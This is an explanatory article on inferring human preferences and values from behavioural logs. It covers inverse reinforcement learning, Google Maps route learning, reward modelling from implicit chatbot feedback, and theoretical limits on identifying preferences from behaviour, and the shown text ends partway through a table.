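# Inferring human values from large behavioural logs: the individual and the aggregate

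## Choices, rewards and behavioural logs

Inferring values from behaviour means working backwards from what people did to what they want. The evidence comes from behavioural logs, which are stored records of people's trips, clicks, purchases or messages in some system. The result is usually a reward function, which scores states, actions or outcomes by how much a person wants them. Economists have long fitted such functions to choices and call them utility functions. Machine learning researchers took up the problem around 2000 and called it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two converged on much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer route preferences.

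Suppose a commuter can drive to work by a river road in 32 minutes or by the motorway in 25. Her navigation app shows her both times every morning, and she takes the river road every working day for a year. She may like the view, hate merging into fast traffic, distrust the app, drop a child at school on the way, or have stopped thinking about the route years ago. The app's log holds about 230 identical choices, and all of these explanations fit them.

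### Rewards, policies and planners

Suppose the commuter's reward function subtracts 0.1 for each minute of driving and adds 1.7 for river scenery. The river road then scores −3.2 + 1.7 = −1.5 and the motorway scores −2.5, so the slower road is better for her by 1.

Her policy is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Take the river road whenever it is open" is part of a policy. (Economists also use "policy" for a tax or a regulation.) The decision model is the assumed link between what a person wants and what she does, including her errors and biases. Its formal version is a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Given the numbers above, a flawless planner returns the river road. If she took the river road yesterday, so does a planner that repeats yesterday's route regardless of the reward function. Rewards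 are hard to infer from behaviour because such different planners can produce the same behaviour.

Values, finally, are what the commuter would endorse wanting on reflection. They may differ from whatever her choices maximise.

A drive is really a series of choices, each of which changes what she can do next. The standard notation for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

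- a set of states S, such as her position, the time and the traffic around her;
- a set of actions A, such as turning left at the junction or driving on;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how she got there. A policy π then has an expected total reward from any starting state:

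V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and choosing actions by π.

This V carries the technical name "value function". It forecasts reward and has nothing to do with values in the sense of reflective endorsement.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, R, and looks for a good policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers R from behaviour. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a set-up in which the analyst has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a sample of the person's behaviour, and looks for the R that would explain it.

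### Why learn a reward at all

A reward function is harder to infer than a policy is to copy, but it still applies when circumstances change. If the river floods and the road closes, a copied rule of "take the river road" gives no guidance, because the log has no row for that situation. The reward function can still score the remaining roads by minutes and scenery to identify the best one.

Rawat and Rust report that Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The version trained by imitation failed completely, but the version with a separately recovered reward could use it to develop a new crawling gait. Economists also want to recover rewards so that they can predict what people would do under conditions that nobody has tried. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its history offers little guide to what a lower tax would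 do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute behaviour under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions. These results are simulated, and their accuracy depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

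Such transfer is not guaranteed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a reward can "in principle" carry over to new dynamics, but that behaviour in a single fixed environment is consistent with more than one reward.

AI researchers have two further motives. First, many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, have no obvious reward to write down, unlike chess, which has win, lose or draw. Second, the data already exist. Supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task, whereas Steinhardt and Evans point out that any record of human behaviour is a potential source for IRL, and they put Facebook's logs alone at trillions of data points. They explain that logs are especially attractive because a computer can store exactly what was on the screen and what the person clicked, while an algorithm has to guess at both the situation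 and the action in a video or a history book.

### Revealed preference and consistency

The idea that choices can stand in for wants goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer behaviour by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first, which an observer can identify without knowing her thoughts.

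For this to work, the commuter's choices have to be consistent. They must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a person chooses X when Y is available, she never chooses Y and rejects X from any set of options that contains both. If the commuter picks the river road over the motorway on Monday, she can't reject it for the motorway on Thursday just because a toll tunnel has opened as a third option.

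Sensible people sometimes violate this axiom, even though it sounds like a minimal requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home, rejecting the tea they chose before. The reversal is reasonable because the visitor learned something about the friend from the longer menu, so "staying for tea" no longer meant the same thing. The axiom assumes that the analyst has described the options the way the chooser sees them.

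Samuelson originally set out to define preference as a pattern of choice. On that view, going from action to preference is hardly an inference, because saying that the commuter prefers the river road just means that she consistently chooses it. Most economists did not go that far, and treat preferences as states of mind that help to cause choices. They still use the term "revealed preference", but in the weaker sense of a preference inferred from a choice on the assumption that people choose what they prefer. This weaker sense has the drawback that the assumption can be false, but it makes "she prefers it" a claim about the commuter that evidence could overturn.

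### Choosing with noise

Revealed preference has two practical weaknesses when applied to a log. First, it ranks options without measuring how strongly a person prefers one to another. We can infer from the commuter's 230 trips along the river that she prefers that road to the motorway, but not by how much. Second, a single exception can change the conclusion. If she takes the motorway once with the same options open, we have to conclude that she is either inconsistent or indifferent between the two roads.

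Most work on logs therefore assumes that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. They choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b)), where the sum runs over all available options b.

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. In an MDP, u(a) becomes the immediate reward plus the discounted reward she can expect afterwards.

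With only two options the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one over the other is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. With β set to 1:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

The commuter's utilities were −1.5 and −2.5, a difference of 1. The probability that she takes the river road is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, or about 15 mornings in 20. Raising β to 3 increases the probability to 0.95. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, only the difference in utilities affects the probability, so adding 100 to both would change nothing.

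An analyst uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the difference from observed choices. If a driver takes the river road on 19 mornings out of 20, the odds are 19 to 1 and the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9. The commuter in the example takes it on all 20 mornings, so the fit keeps improving however large the difference becomes. Her record therefore gives no finite estimate unless the analyst adds something from outside it, such as a prior assumption or other people's trips.

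Chatbot developers also use the Bradley–Terry model. A person compares two answers and picks one. A reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer, gives each answer a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method of adjusting these scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. Developers then use the reward model to train or select the chatbot's behaviour.

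*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports one defence of the exponential rule, which is that it adds as little as possible to the assumption that people do nearly as well as they could. Of all choice rules whose expected reward falls short of the best by a given amount, it is the most random. Economists instead defend it by supposing that the commuter always picks what is best for her, but that each option's utility includes a daily shock, such as a headache, an errand or a phone call, that she can see and the analyst cannot. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the same formula results.

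On the economists' account, the odd morning on the motorway was the right choice that day. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead uses the rule to model an inability to optimise, which makes that choice a mistake. The formula for a single choice is the same either way, so no number of such choices can show whether it was a mistake. Kang (2026) proves a related result for whole sequences of choices in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. The model with hidden shocks predicts exactly the same data as the machine learning version, in which the person gets a bonus for varying her actions.

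### What a log row holds

An invented extract from the navigation app's log might look like this:

| Traveller | Day | Situation | Options shown | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | Monday | home, 07:40, dry | motorway 25 min, river road 32 min | river road |
| 4471 | Tuesday | home, 07:42, rain | motorway 31 min, river road 33 min | river road |
| 9025 | Tuesday | home, 07:55, rain | motorway 30 min, river road 34 min | motorway |

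The log has no column for rewards, which is the one that matters most. Kang describes the usual data set as a list of states, actions and next states, and remarks that the absence of rewards is what makes the problem an inverse one. The log also omits the traveller's beliefs, such as whether 4471 trusts the 25 minutes.

The options column in a log records the options a person was shown, which are not necessarily the ones she considered. Many logs do not store even the options shown, so researchers reconstruct them. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* criticises some route-choice models for generating the alternatives with an algorithm that lists the few shortest paths, because the length of the list depends on what is convenient to compute. If a commuter never thought of taking the motorway, her trips are no evidence that she rejected it.

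Behavioural logs also tend to miss what happens away from the system. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. A web log would probably capture the reading, but it would be much less likely to capture the exam, or the internship that the student got by passing it, which were the reasons for the reading. An analyst who has only the log can't fill the gap by experiment, because the log is fixed. The analyst can't, for example, test what 4471 would have done if the river road had been closed last March.

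Panel data are repeated observations of the same people over time, such as the table's records for traveller 4471. Repeated cross-sections sample different people on each occasion, as most opinion polls do. Pooled data combine many people's choices without tracking who made which, so deleting the traveller column would turn the table into pooled data. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate what is lost without panel data with a candidate whose support rises by 2 points between two polls of different voters. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. The polls would look the same in both cases, but panel data would distinguish them. Steinhardt and Evans expected short snapshots of many people to be far more plentiful than long records of one person. Companies such as Google and Facebook do hold long records of individuals, but mainly of people's online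 activity.

### Three inferences

Getting from the table to a statement about what traveller 4471 values takes three separate steps, and each can fail while the others succeed.

Inferring that a driver prefers a road because she took it requires a decision model, and habit is an obvious threat to the usual models. Liu (2022), in *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior*, experimentally gave car commuters with a habitual route traffic information that recommended the best one. Most of them switched at first, but the information lost its influence over time, and some participants returned to automatic, repeated choices. A few may have found that they liked their old route better, but if habit explains even part of the return, a long run of identical choices is weaker evidence of preference than its length suggests.

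**From preference to value.** Suppose she does prefer the river road and would say so. On reflection, she might still rather have the 14 minutes a day at home. Philosophers use the term "ideally considered preferences" for those a person would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Recording more trips of the same kind would not help, because they are evidence of what she prefers now.

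**From population to person.** A model fitted to every driver in the city might put the scenery bonus at 0.2 instead of 1.7. Even if that described the city fairly, using it to plan her route would send her down the motorway every morning. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* cites a real-world route-choice experiment in which Tawfik and Rakha found that models of the whole road network and models of individual drivers gave very different patterns of route choice.

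## How a reward function is learned from millions of recorded choices

Fitting a reward function to a log means searching for the rewards that would have made the recorded choices likely. For routes, the classic method is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed to model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It applies the noisily rational rule to whole routes at once and repeats four steps:

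1. Guess a reward for each feature of a route, such as a minute of driving or a left turn.
2. Compute the policy that those rewards imply, giving each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.
3. Compare how much of each feature this policy would produce with how much the recorded trips contain.
4. Raise the reward of any feature that the log contains more of than predicted, lower the reward of any that it contains less of, and go back to step 2.

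### A two-route example

Suppose 100 drivers make the commuter's trip, and 60 of them take the river road. If we fix the penalty for driving at 0.1 per minute, the only value left to learn is w, the bonus for scenery. The motorway then scores −2.5 and the river road −3.2 + w.

The fit starts with w = 0. At that value, the river road is worse by 0.7, so the noisily rational rule gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.7) ≈ 0.33. Its share of the choices in the log is 0.60. The update adds a multiple of the gap, 0.27, to w. With a multiple of 2, w becomes 0.54, and the next round starts from there.

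| Round | Scenery bonus w | Predicted river share | Recorded river share | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.03 |

The corrections shrink as the gap closes, and w settles at about 1.1, where the predicted share is 0.60. The log odds give the same answer directly, since ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4 and making up for the slower road takes another 0.7. In the fitted model, the view is worth 11 minutes of driving, but this may not be true for any of the 100 drivers, because the log would look the same if 60 of them always took the river road and the other 40 never did.

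Real routes have many features, and many different distributions over routes would reproduce the recorded averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would favour some routes for reasons that the features do not supply. As with single choices, this turns out to be the exponential distribution, which step 2 uses:

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z.

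Here f lists the route's features, θ lists their rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The correction in step 4 is the recorded average of f minus the predicted average. Changing θ in this direction increases the likelihood of the recorded routes fastest, so the procedure is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting. On a road network, where a given turn always leads to the same road, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one, because the likelihood has none.

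Once the fitted policy's average feature values match the drivers', it earns as much reward as the drivers did, whatever weights they really put on those features. Ziebart and colleagues offer this as a guarantee, and it is a good one for imitation. But because it holds for any weights, a perfect match does not prove that the method has found the true ones.

### From two routes to a city

A city has far too many routes to list, so the method computes step 2 junction by junction. It starts at the destination, which has a value of 0, and works backwards, giving each earlier point the value

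V(s) = log Σ exp( r(s, a) + V(s′) ),

where the sum runs over the available turns a, and s′ is the road that each turn leads to. The probability of a turn is then exp( r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) ). In the two-route example with w = 1.1, the value at home is log(e^−2.1 + e^−2.5) ≈ −1.59, and the river road's probability is exp(−2.1 + 1.59) ≈ 0.60, as before. A forward pass then starts at the origin and spreads the probability along the roads, which gives the expected number of visits to each one. Every trip with a new destination needs its own backward pass, and every update of the rewards means doing the passes again.

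Ziebart and colleagues had GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They cut these into about 13,000 trips, threw out roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and described each remaining route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The model was given only the start and end of each test trip, and its most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's route by distance in 53% of cases. The fastest route matched that closely in 43% of cases.

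The researchers call the result the drivers' "collective utility function". It uses one set of weights for all 25 drivers, although the researchers note that the method could also fit a single user's trips.

They also compared their model with one that applies the noisy rule at each junction and assumes perfect driving afterwards. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction-by-junction model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the route that branches off alone gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The drivers' tastes are the same in both models, so the difference comes only from the assumption about how they choose.

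### The Google Maps study

Pittsburgh's road network had about 300,000 states. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a worldwide network with 200 million states. They used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, all from two weeks of trips in the app's navigation mode, with identifying details removed. The average drive lasted 13 minutes and crossed about 100 road segments.

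Google had a practical reason to learn rewards rather than a policy. The reward for a stretch of road does not depend on where the driver is going, so the company can compute it once, store it, and use a fast search to find the highest-reward route for any request. A policy would have to specify a separate action for every combination of location and destination.

The reward model has 360 million parameters. Nearly all of them are adjustments, one for each link in the road graph. A small neural network adds a score based on general features such as predicted travel time, distance, road type and surface. The researchers split the world into regions and trained a separate set of rewards for each. Training took 1.4 years of GPU time in total.

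Full maximum-entropy planning is expensive at this scale, so Barnes and colleagues devised a cheaper algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). It joins a stochastic planner, which spreads probability over many routes, to a deterministic one, which follows only the best:

1. A standard shortest-path search finds the best achievable reward from each point to the destination.
2. Starting from those values, the algorithm applies the backward formula above H times.
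3. The resulting policy chooses noisily for H steps from the recorded route, and then follows the single best route to the destination.
4. The algorithm compares this policy's visits with the recorded ones and updates the rewards, as before.

RHIP becomes maximum-entropy IRL when the horizon, H, is infinite, the junction-by-junction model when H is 1, and a fully deterministic planner when H is 0. The researchers found that H = 10 worked best, and it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that it may also be closer to how people plan, thinking carefully about the next few turns and only roughly about the rest. The evidence for this hypothesis is that H = 10 predicted routes slightly better.

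### What the gains measure

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that learned rewards increased how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the person took, with relative gains of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, such as scooters and mopeds. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched 42.8% of drives worldwide, and the learned rewards matched 49.6%, or about 7 more trips in every 100. For two-wheelers the rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, but only in nine test cities, because worldwide data did not exist.

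In about half of cases, the largest published IRL system suggests the exact route the traveller took. This test is strict because a suggestion that differs by one side street counts as a miss. A more lenient measure is the share of road links in either route that appear in both. On that measure, the worldwide score for driving rose from 69% to 72%.

The results from the nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

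| How the system scores roads | Driving: exact match | Two-wheelers: exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on general road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on general road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One learned adjustment per road link | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus per-link adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

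The four learned versions all use RHIP. Learning from general features, the part most like a preference that a driver could apply in another town, beat the penalties by 3.6 percentage points for driving. Adding the per-link adjustments gained another 4 points. The choice of planner mattered much less. With the same full reward model, maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1% of drives and RHIP matched 50.3%.

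That small difference is convenient for Google but less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what drivers value, because two planners can yield somewhat different rewards for the same drivers while predicting their routes almost equally well.

### A gate in Nottingham

The per-link adjustments are also the easiest to inspect. In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate is almost never closed, and people regularly drove through. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which let Google Maps suggest the better route.

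This improves routing, and Barnes reports that the reward model also produced "intuitive wins" in live experiments with users. But the reward learned for the Nottingham road reflects a gap in the map rather than a special fondness for that road. Drivers knew that the gate was open, the map did not record it, and the fitting procedure could account for the difference only by changing the reward function. The reverse happened in Spokane, where the map wrongly marked a stretch with flexible posts as drivable, and the model learned a large negative reward for it.

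In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) describe how one recorded choice can have several explanations. Someone who drives around a toll road may be sensitive to the price, have a school drop-off to make, lack access to a suitable vehicle, not know about the road, or be avoiding traffic caused by other people. The GPS record may also have a gap in it. A flexible reward model can fold all six explanations into the reward, but each would lead to a different prediction if the toll changed. They propose keeping known facts out of the reward. A closed road belongs in the list of available actions, and GPS error belongs in a separate model of how the data came about.

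Barnes and colleagues also tested the rewards learned in each region on trips from other regions, and performance dropped. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences. Preferences may explain part of it, but roads, traffic and map errors also differ between regions, and the test does not separate their effects from those of preferences.

The paper acknowledges that even after a large effort to remove noisy and "sub-optimal" routes, the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. The cleaning is a little circular, since you can't call a route sub-optimal without some prior view of what the driver wanted.

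Every trip also came from someone with navigation running. A driver who follows the suggested route without thinking leaves the same record as one who would have chosen that road anyway. Tran and colleagues similarly object that the platform helped select the routes, so they don't necessarily reveal what the population prefers. Outsiders can't check how much this matters, because Google cannot release the data for privacy reasons.

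### Route models since 2023

Later work has mostly extended the method to richer rewards and new kinds of records. Tran and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, describe a model of Shanghai taxi trips that could predict routes to destinations left out of its training data. Other studies have fitted rewards to whole days of activity, using mobile-phone signals or travel surveys from cities such as Singapore. One of the more useful advances handles gaps in GPS traces by summing over every route that could fill them, so the analyst no longer has to guess one route and treat it as fact.

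The reviewers find much less evidence on how models perform after an actual intervention, such as a new toll or a closure, or on a different road network. These cases are supposed to justify learning a reward.

### What a chatbot log records

Route logs suit IRL because every trip has a destination and a map shows the alternative routes. In an ordinary chatbot log, the user sees one answer and usually does nothing that the developer could count as a judgement of it. Rating buttons help only a little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, put the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3%, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

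Developers therefore look for implicit feedback, which is ordinary behaviour that gives some indication of whether an answer was good, such as copying it into a document, rephrasing a question the chatbot misunderstood, or complaining. These signals are more common than ratings but still absent from many conversations. In WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 real conversations that GPT-4 labelled for signs of satisfaction, about 12% showed dissatisfaction, 5% showed satisfaction, and more than 80% showed neither clearly.

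The silence would do little harm if satisfied users all had the same chance of speaking up. But people copy code and facts far more readily than they copy a friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express this as a product:

copy = liking × acting.

Each term is 1 or 0. A copy appears in the log only if the user liked the answer and was inclined to act on it. A missing copy can mean that the user disliked the answer, had no use for a copy, or both.

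### How copy rates can rank two answers wrongly

Suppose a chatbot has two answers to "How do I cancel my gym membership?" and shows each to 1,000 people. The first is a draft letter, which 50% of readers like and 60% would copy if they liked it. The second points to the cancel button in the gym's app. More readers like this one (80%), but only 10% would copy it if they liked it, because there is nothing to paste. Assume that liking and readiness to copy are independent for each answer.

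| Readers | Draft letter | Cancel button |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it and copied it | 300 | 80 |
| Liked it but did not copy it | 200 | 720 |
| Disliked it, but would have copied a good one | 300 | 20 |
| Disliked it and would not have copied it anyway | 200 | 180 |
| **Total who liked it** | **500** | **800** |

The log contains only the top row. People copied the letter 30% of the time and the answer about the button 8% of the time, even though far more people liked the answer about the button. A reward model that treats every missing copy as a dislike would therefore teach the chatbot to write letters.

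If the developer knew that 60% and 10% of readers were ready to copy, the fix would be simple division: 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 and 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. The log does not contain those rates. Wang, Yang and colleagues estimate them with two small neural networks that both work from the text of the question and answer. One predicts p, the chance that a user likes the answer, and the other predicts t, the chance that the user would act. For someone who did not copy, the probability that they liked the answer anyway is

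p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

This comes to 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 for the letter and 0.72 / 0.92 ≈ 0.78 for the button. The method, ImplicitRM, therefore treats each silent reader of the second answer as 78% of a like and 22% of a dislike. It updates both networks using these percentages, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats.

### How well the correction works

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of belonging to each group are correct, but that is a strong assumption. A copy rate of 30% could mean that users like 50% of answers and copy 60% of those they like, or that they like 60% and copy 50% of those. The formulas treat the two factors symmetrically, so copies alone can't show which network has learned liking and which has learned the habit of copying. Something else has to separate them, such as the networks' starting points or what the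 underlying language model already encodes about good answers.

The test results are encouraging, though the missing feedback was simulated. The researchers took three data sets in which people or models had rated answers explicitly, and hid most of that information to imitate a copy log. They then measured how much of the variation in the original ratings each method recovered. On UltraFeedback, a general set of rated answers, treating missing feedback as dislike explained 15% of the variation, the best rival method 48%, and ImplicitRM 52%. On a safety data set, the figures were 55%, 75% and 79%.

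The correction helped most when few users acted. When only a tenth of satisfied users acted, it explained about 65 percentage points more of the variation on UltraFeedback than the naive method did, but when nine-tenths acted, the advantage fell to about 10 points. Real chatbot users are probably closer to the one-tenth case, so the potential benefit is large. A test on a real log, with a separate survey of users who didn't act, would be much stronger evidence than any of these simulations.

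ImplicitRM also assumes that users like every answer they copy. The paper mentions misclicks as an exception, but a user might also copy a bad answer to show a colleague how wrong it is. Even when someone copies an answer because they like it, the copy shows only what they wanted at that moment, which can conflict with what they say they want.

Another approach is to record more of what silent users do. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. In side-by-side comparisons, a reward model given only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, partly because people have to scroll through long answers.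 But the workers read in very different ways, so the same pause can mean different things from different people. Some went steadily to the end, some kept doubling back, and some hardly read the answer at all.

### Complaints and corrections

A complaint is easier to interpret than silence, and it often explains what went wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues built their training method, DRIFT, around complaints. For each answer that a user objected to, DRIFT has the current chatbot write a new one, then trains the chatbot to prefer the new answer to the old. It assumes, without checking, that the new answer will usually be better. Two rounds of this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that trained on answers users had liked lowered the score to 37.9.

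*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on users' feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one, and concludes that the feedback is a noisy signal.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the scoring is partly at fault. They asked two models to revise answers that had drawn negative feedback in real conversations, with and without showing them the feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. They then gave an AI judge the pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If this is right, developers who rely on AI judges may be discarding useful feedback because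 the judges fail to detect the improvements it leads to. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check.

Before running the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered the feedback by having a model decide whether each piece contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% did. In one of the other cases, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. The correction is excellent evidence of what that user wants, but if a developer pools it with everyone else's, the chatbot learns that people who ask for pasta want it vegan. For this reason, some newer methods, such as *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), keep each user's revision requests separate. So far, the evidence that this makes a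 chatbot suit its user better comes from simulated users.

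## Why behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants

The hardest part of inferring what a person wants would remain even if the log of their behaviour were complete. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an analyst who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what one person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this version easy because it removes the limits on data and computation, but he still considered it wide open and expected it to be very tough even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

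A woman declines dessert whenever a waiter offers it. In the complete table, she also declines when the dessert is free, when it is her birthday and when nobody is watching. But the table doesn't show whether declining serves what she wants or is a mistake. She may dislike sweet food, or love it but care more about her health. Or she may love it, have no good reason to refuse, and refuse anyway because her parents thought dessert was greedy. The table includes what she would say if the waiter asked her why, but her answer is also behaviour, and she might answer out of politeness or be wrong about her own reasons.

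### Why better prediction only gives a better copy

If we only want to predict the woman's choices, the table is already perfect. An assistant built on it would decline dessert for her exactly when she would have. Christiano objects that perfect accuracy takes us to "human mimicry and no farther". An assistant meant to choose better than she does has to know which of her choices to copy. That depends on the part of the decision model that describes her mistakes, the error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

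An analyst can't find the right error model just by checking predictions. Suppose one model treats a person's refusals as self-control and another treats them as an irrational inhibition. Both predict that she will refuse, so her choices can't be used to decide between them.

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of people and good imitations of experts, so he was interested in the part of the problem that these would not solve. He doubted that it had a tidy answer. If we found a principled way to ask what the human brain optimises, he thought the answer would probably be something like reproductive success, which does not help with everyday choices such as whether to order cake. He also thought progress in cognitive science might only show that the question was badly defined.

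### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into mathematics. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), made up of a planner and a reward function with values between −1 and 1. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π. A pair is compatible with the observations if

p(R) = π.

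Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy π perfectly, so watching the woman for another ten years would add nothing. We can reduce her life to one state, in which the waiter offers dessert, and two actions, eating and declining. Her policy is to decline.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

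Suppose we guess that the woman loves dessert as much as the scale allows, with a reward of +1 for eating it and −1 for declining. A planner that declines dessert whatever the reward would still produce her behaviour from that guess. It would do the same with any other reward function, so her behaviour can't rule out any of them. Her behaviour does rule out some planners, since one that always accepts dessert can't produce it from any reward function.

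Treating the problem as one of probabilities doesn't avoid this. Bayes' rule needs the probability of her behaviour given each reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p.

The prior probability of each planner, P(p), has to come from outside the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

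### What the ignorance can cost

Suppose a helper has to act for the woman without knowing her reward function. The helper's regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the helper's own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a similar problem. Whatever policy h the helper follows,

max over R of Reg(h, R) ≥ ½ · max over h′ and R of Reg(h′, R).

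In words, some reward function makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make.

In the dessert case, suppose the helper orders dessert for her with probability q. If she hates it, ordering is worth −1 and not ordering is worth +1. The helper's average reward is then 1 − 2q, while the best policy gets 1, so the regret is 2q. If she loves it, the two values swap and the regret is 2(1 − q). At least one of these regrets is 1 or more, which is half the largest possible regret of 2. Setting q to 1/2 gives a regret of exactly 1 in both cases, the smallest worst-case regret possible.

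Both reward functions are compatible with even a complete record of her behaviour, so the helper cannot guarantee doing better than a coin toss. This worst-case result leaves open how likely it is that she loves dessert, which most of us would feel able to guess.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

No Free Lunch theorems like this one usually matter much less once we prefer simpler explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out a planner that ignores what the woman wants, even though such a planner sounds contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

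They construct three degenerate pairs, each of which produces the right behaviour from an absurd account of the person:

| Planner | Reward for declining | Reward for eating | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy for any reward | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and declines anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Declining is itself what she wants |
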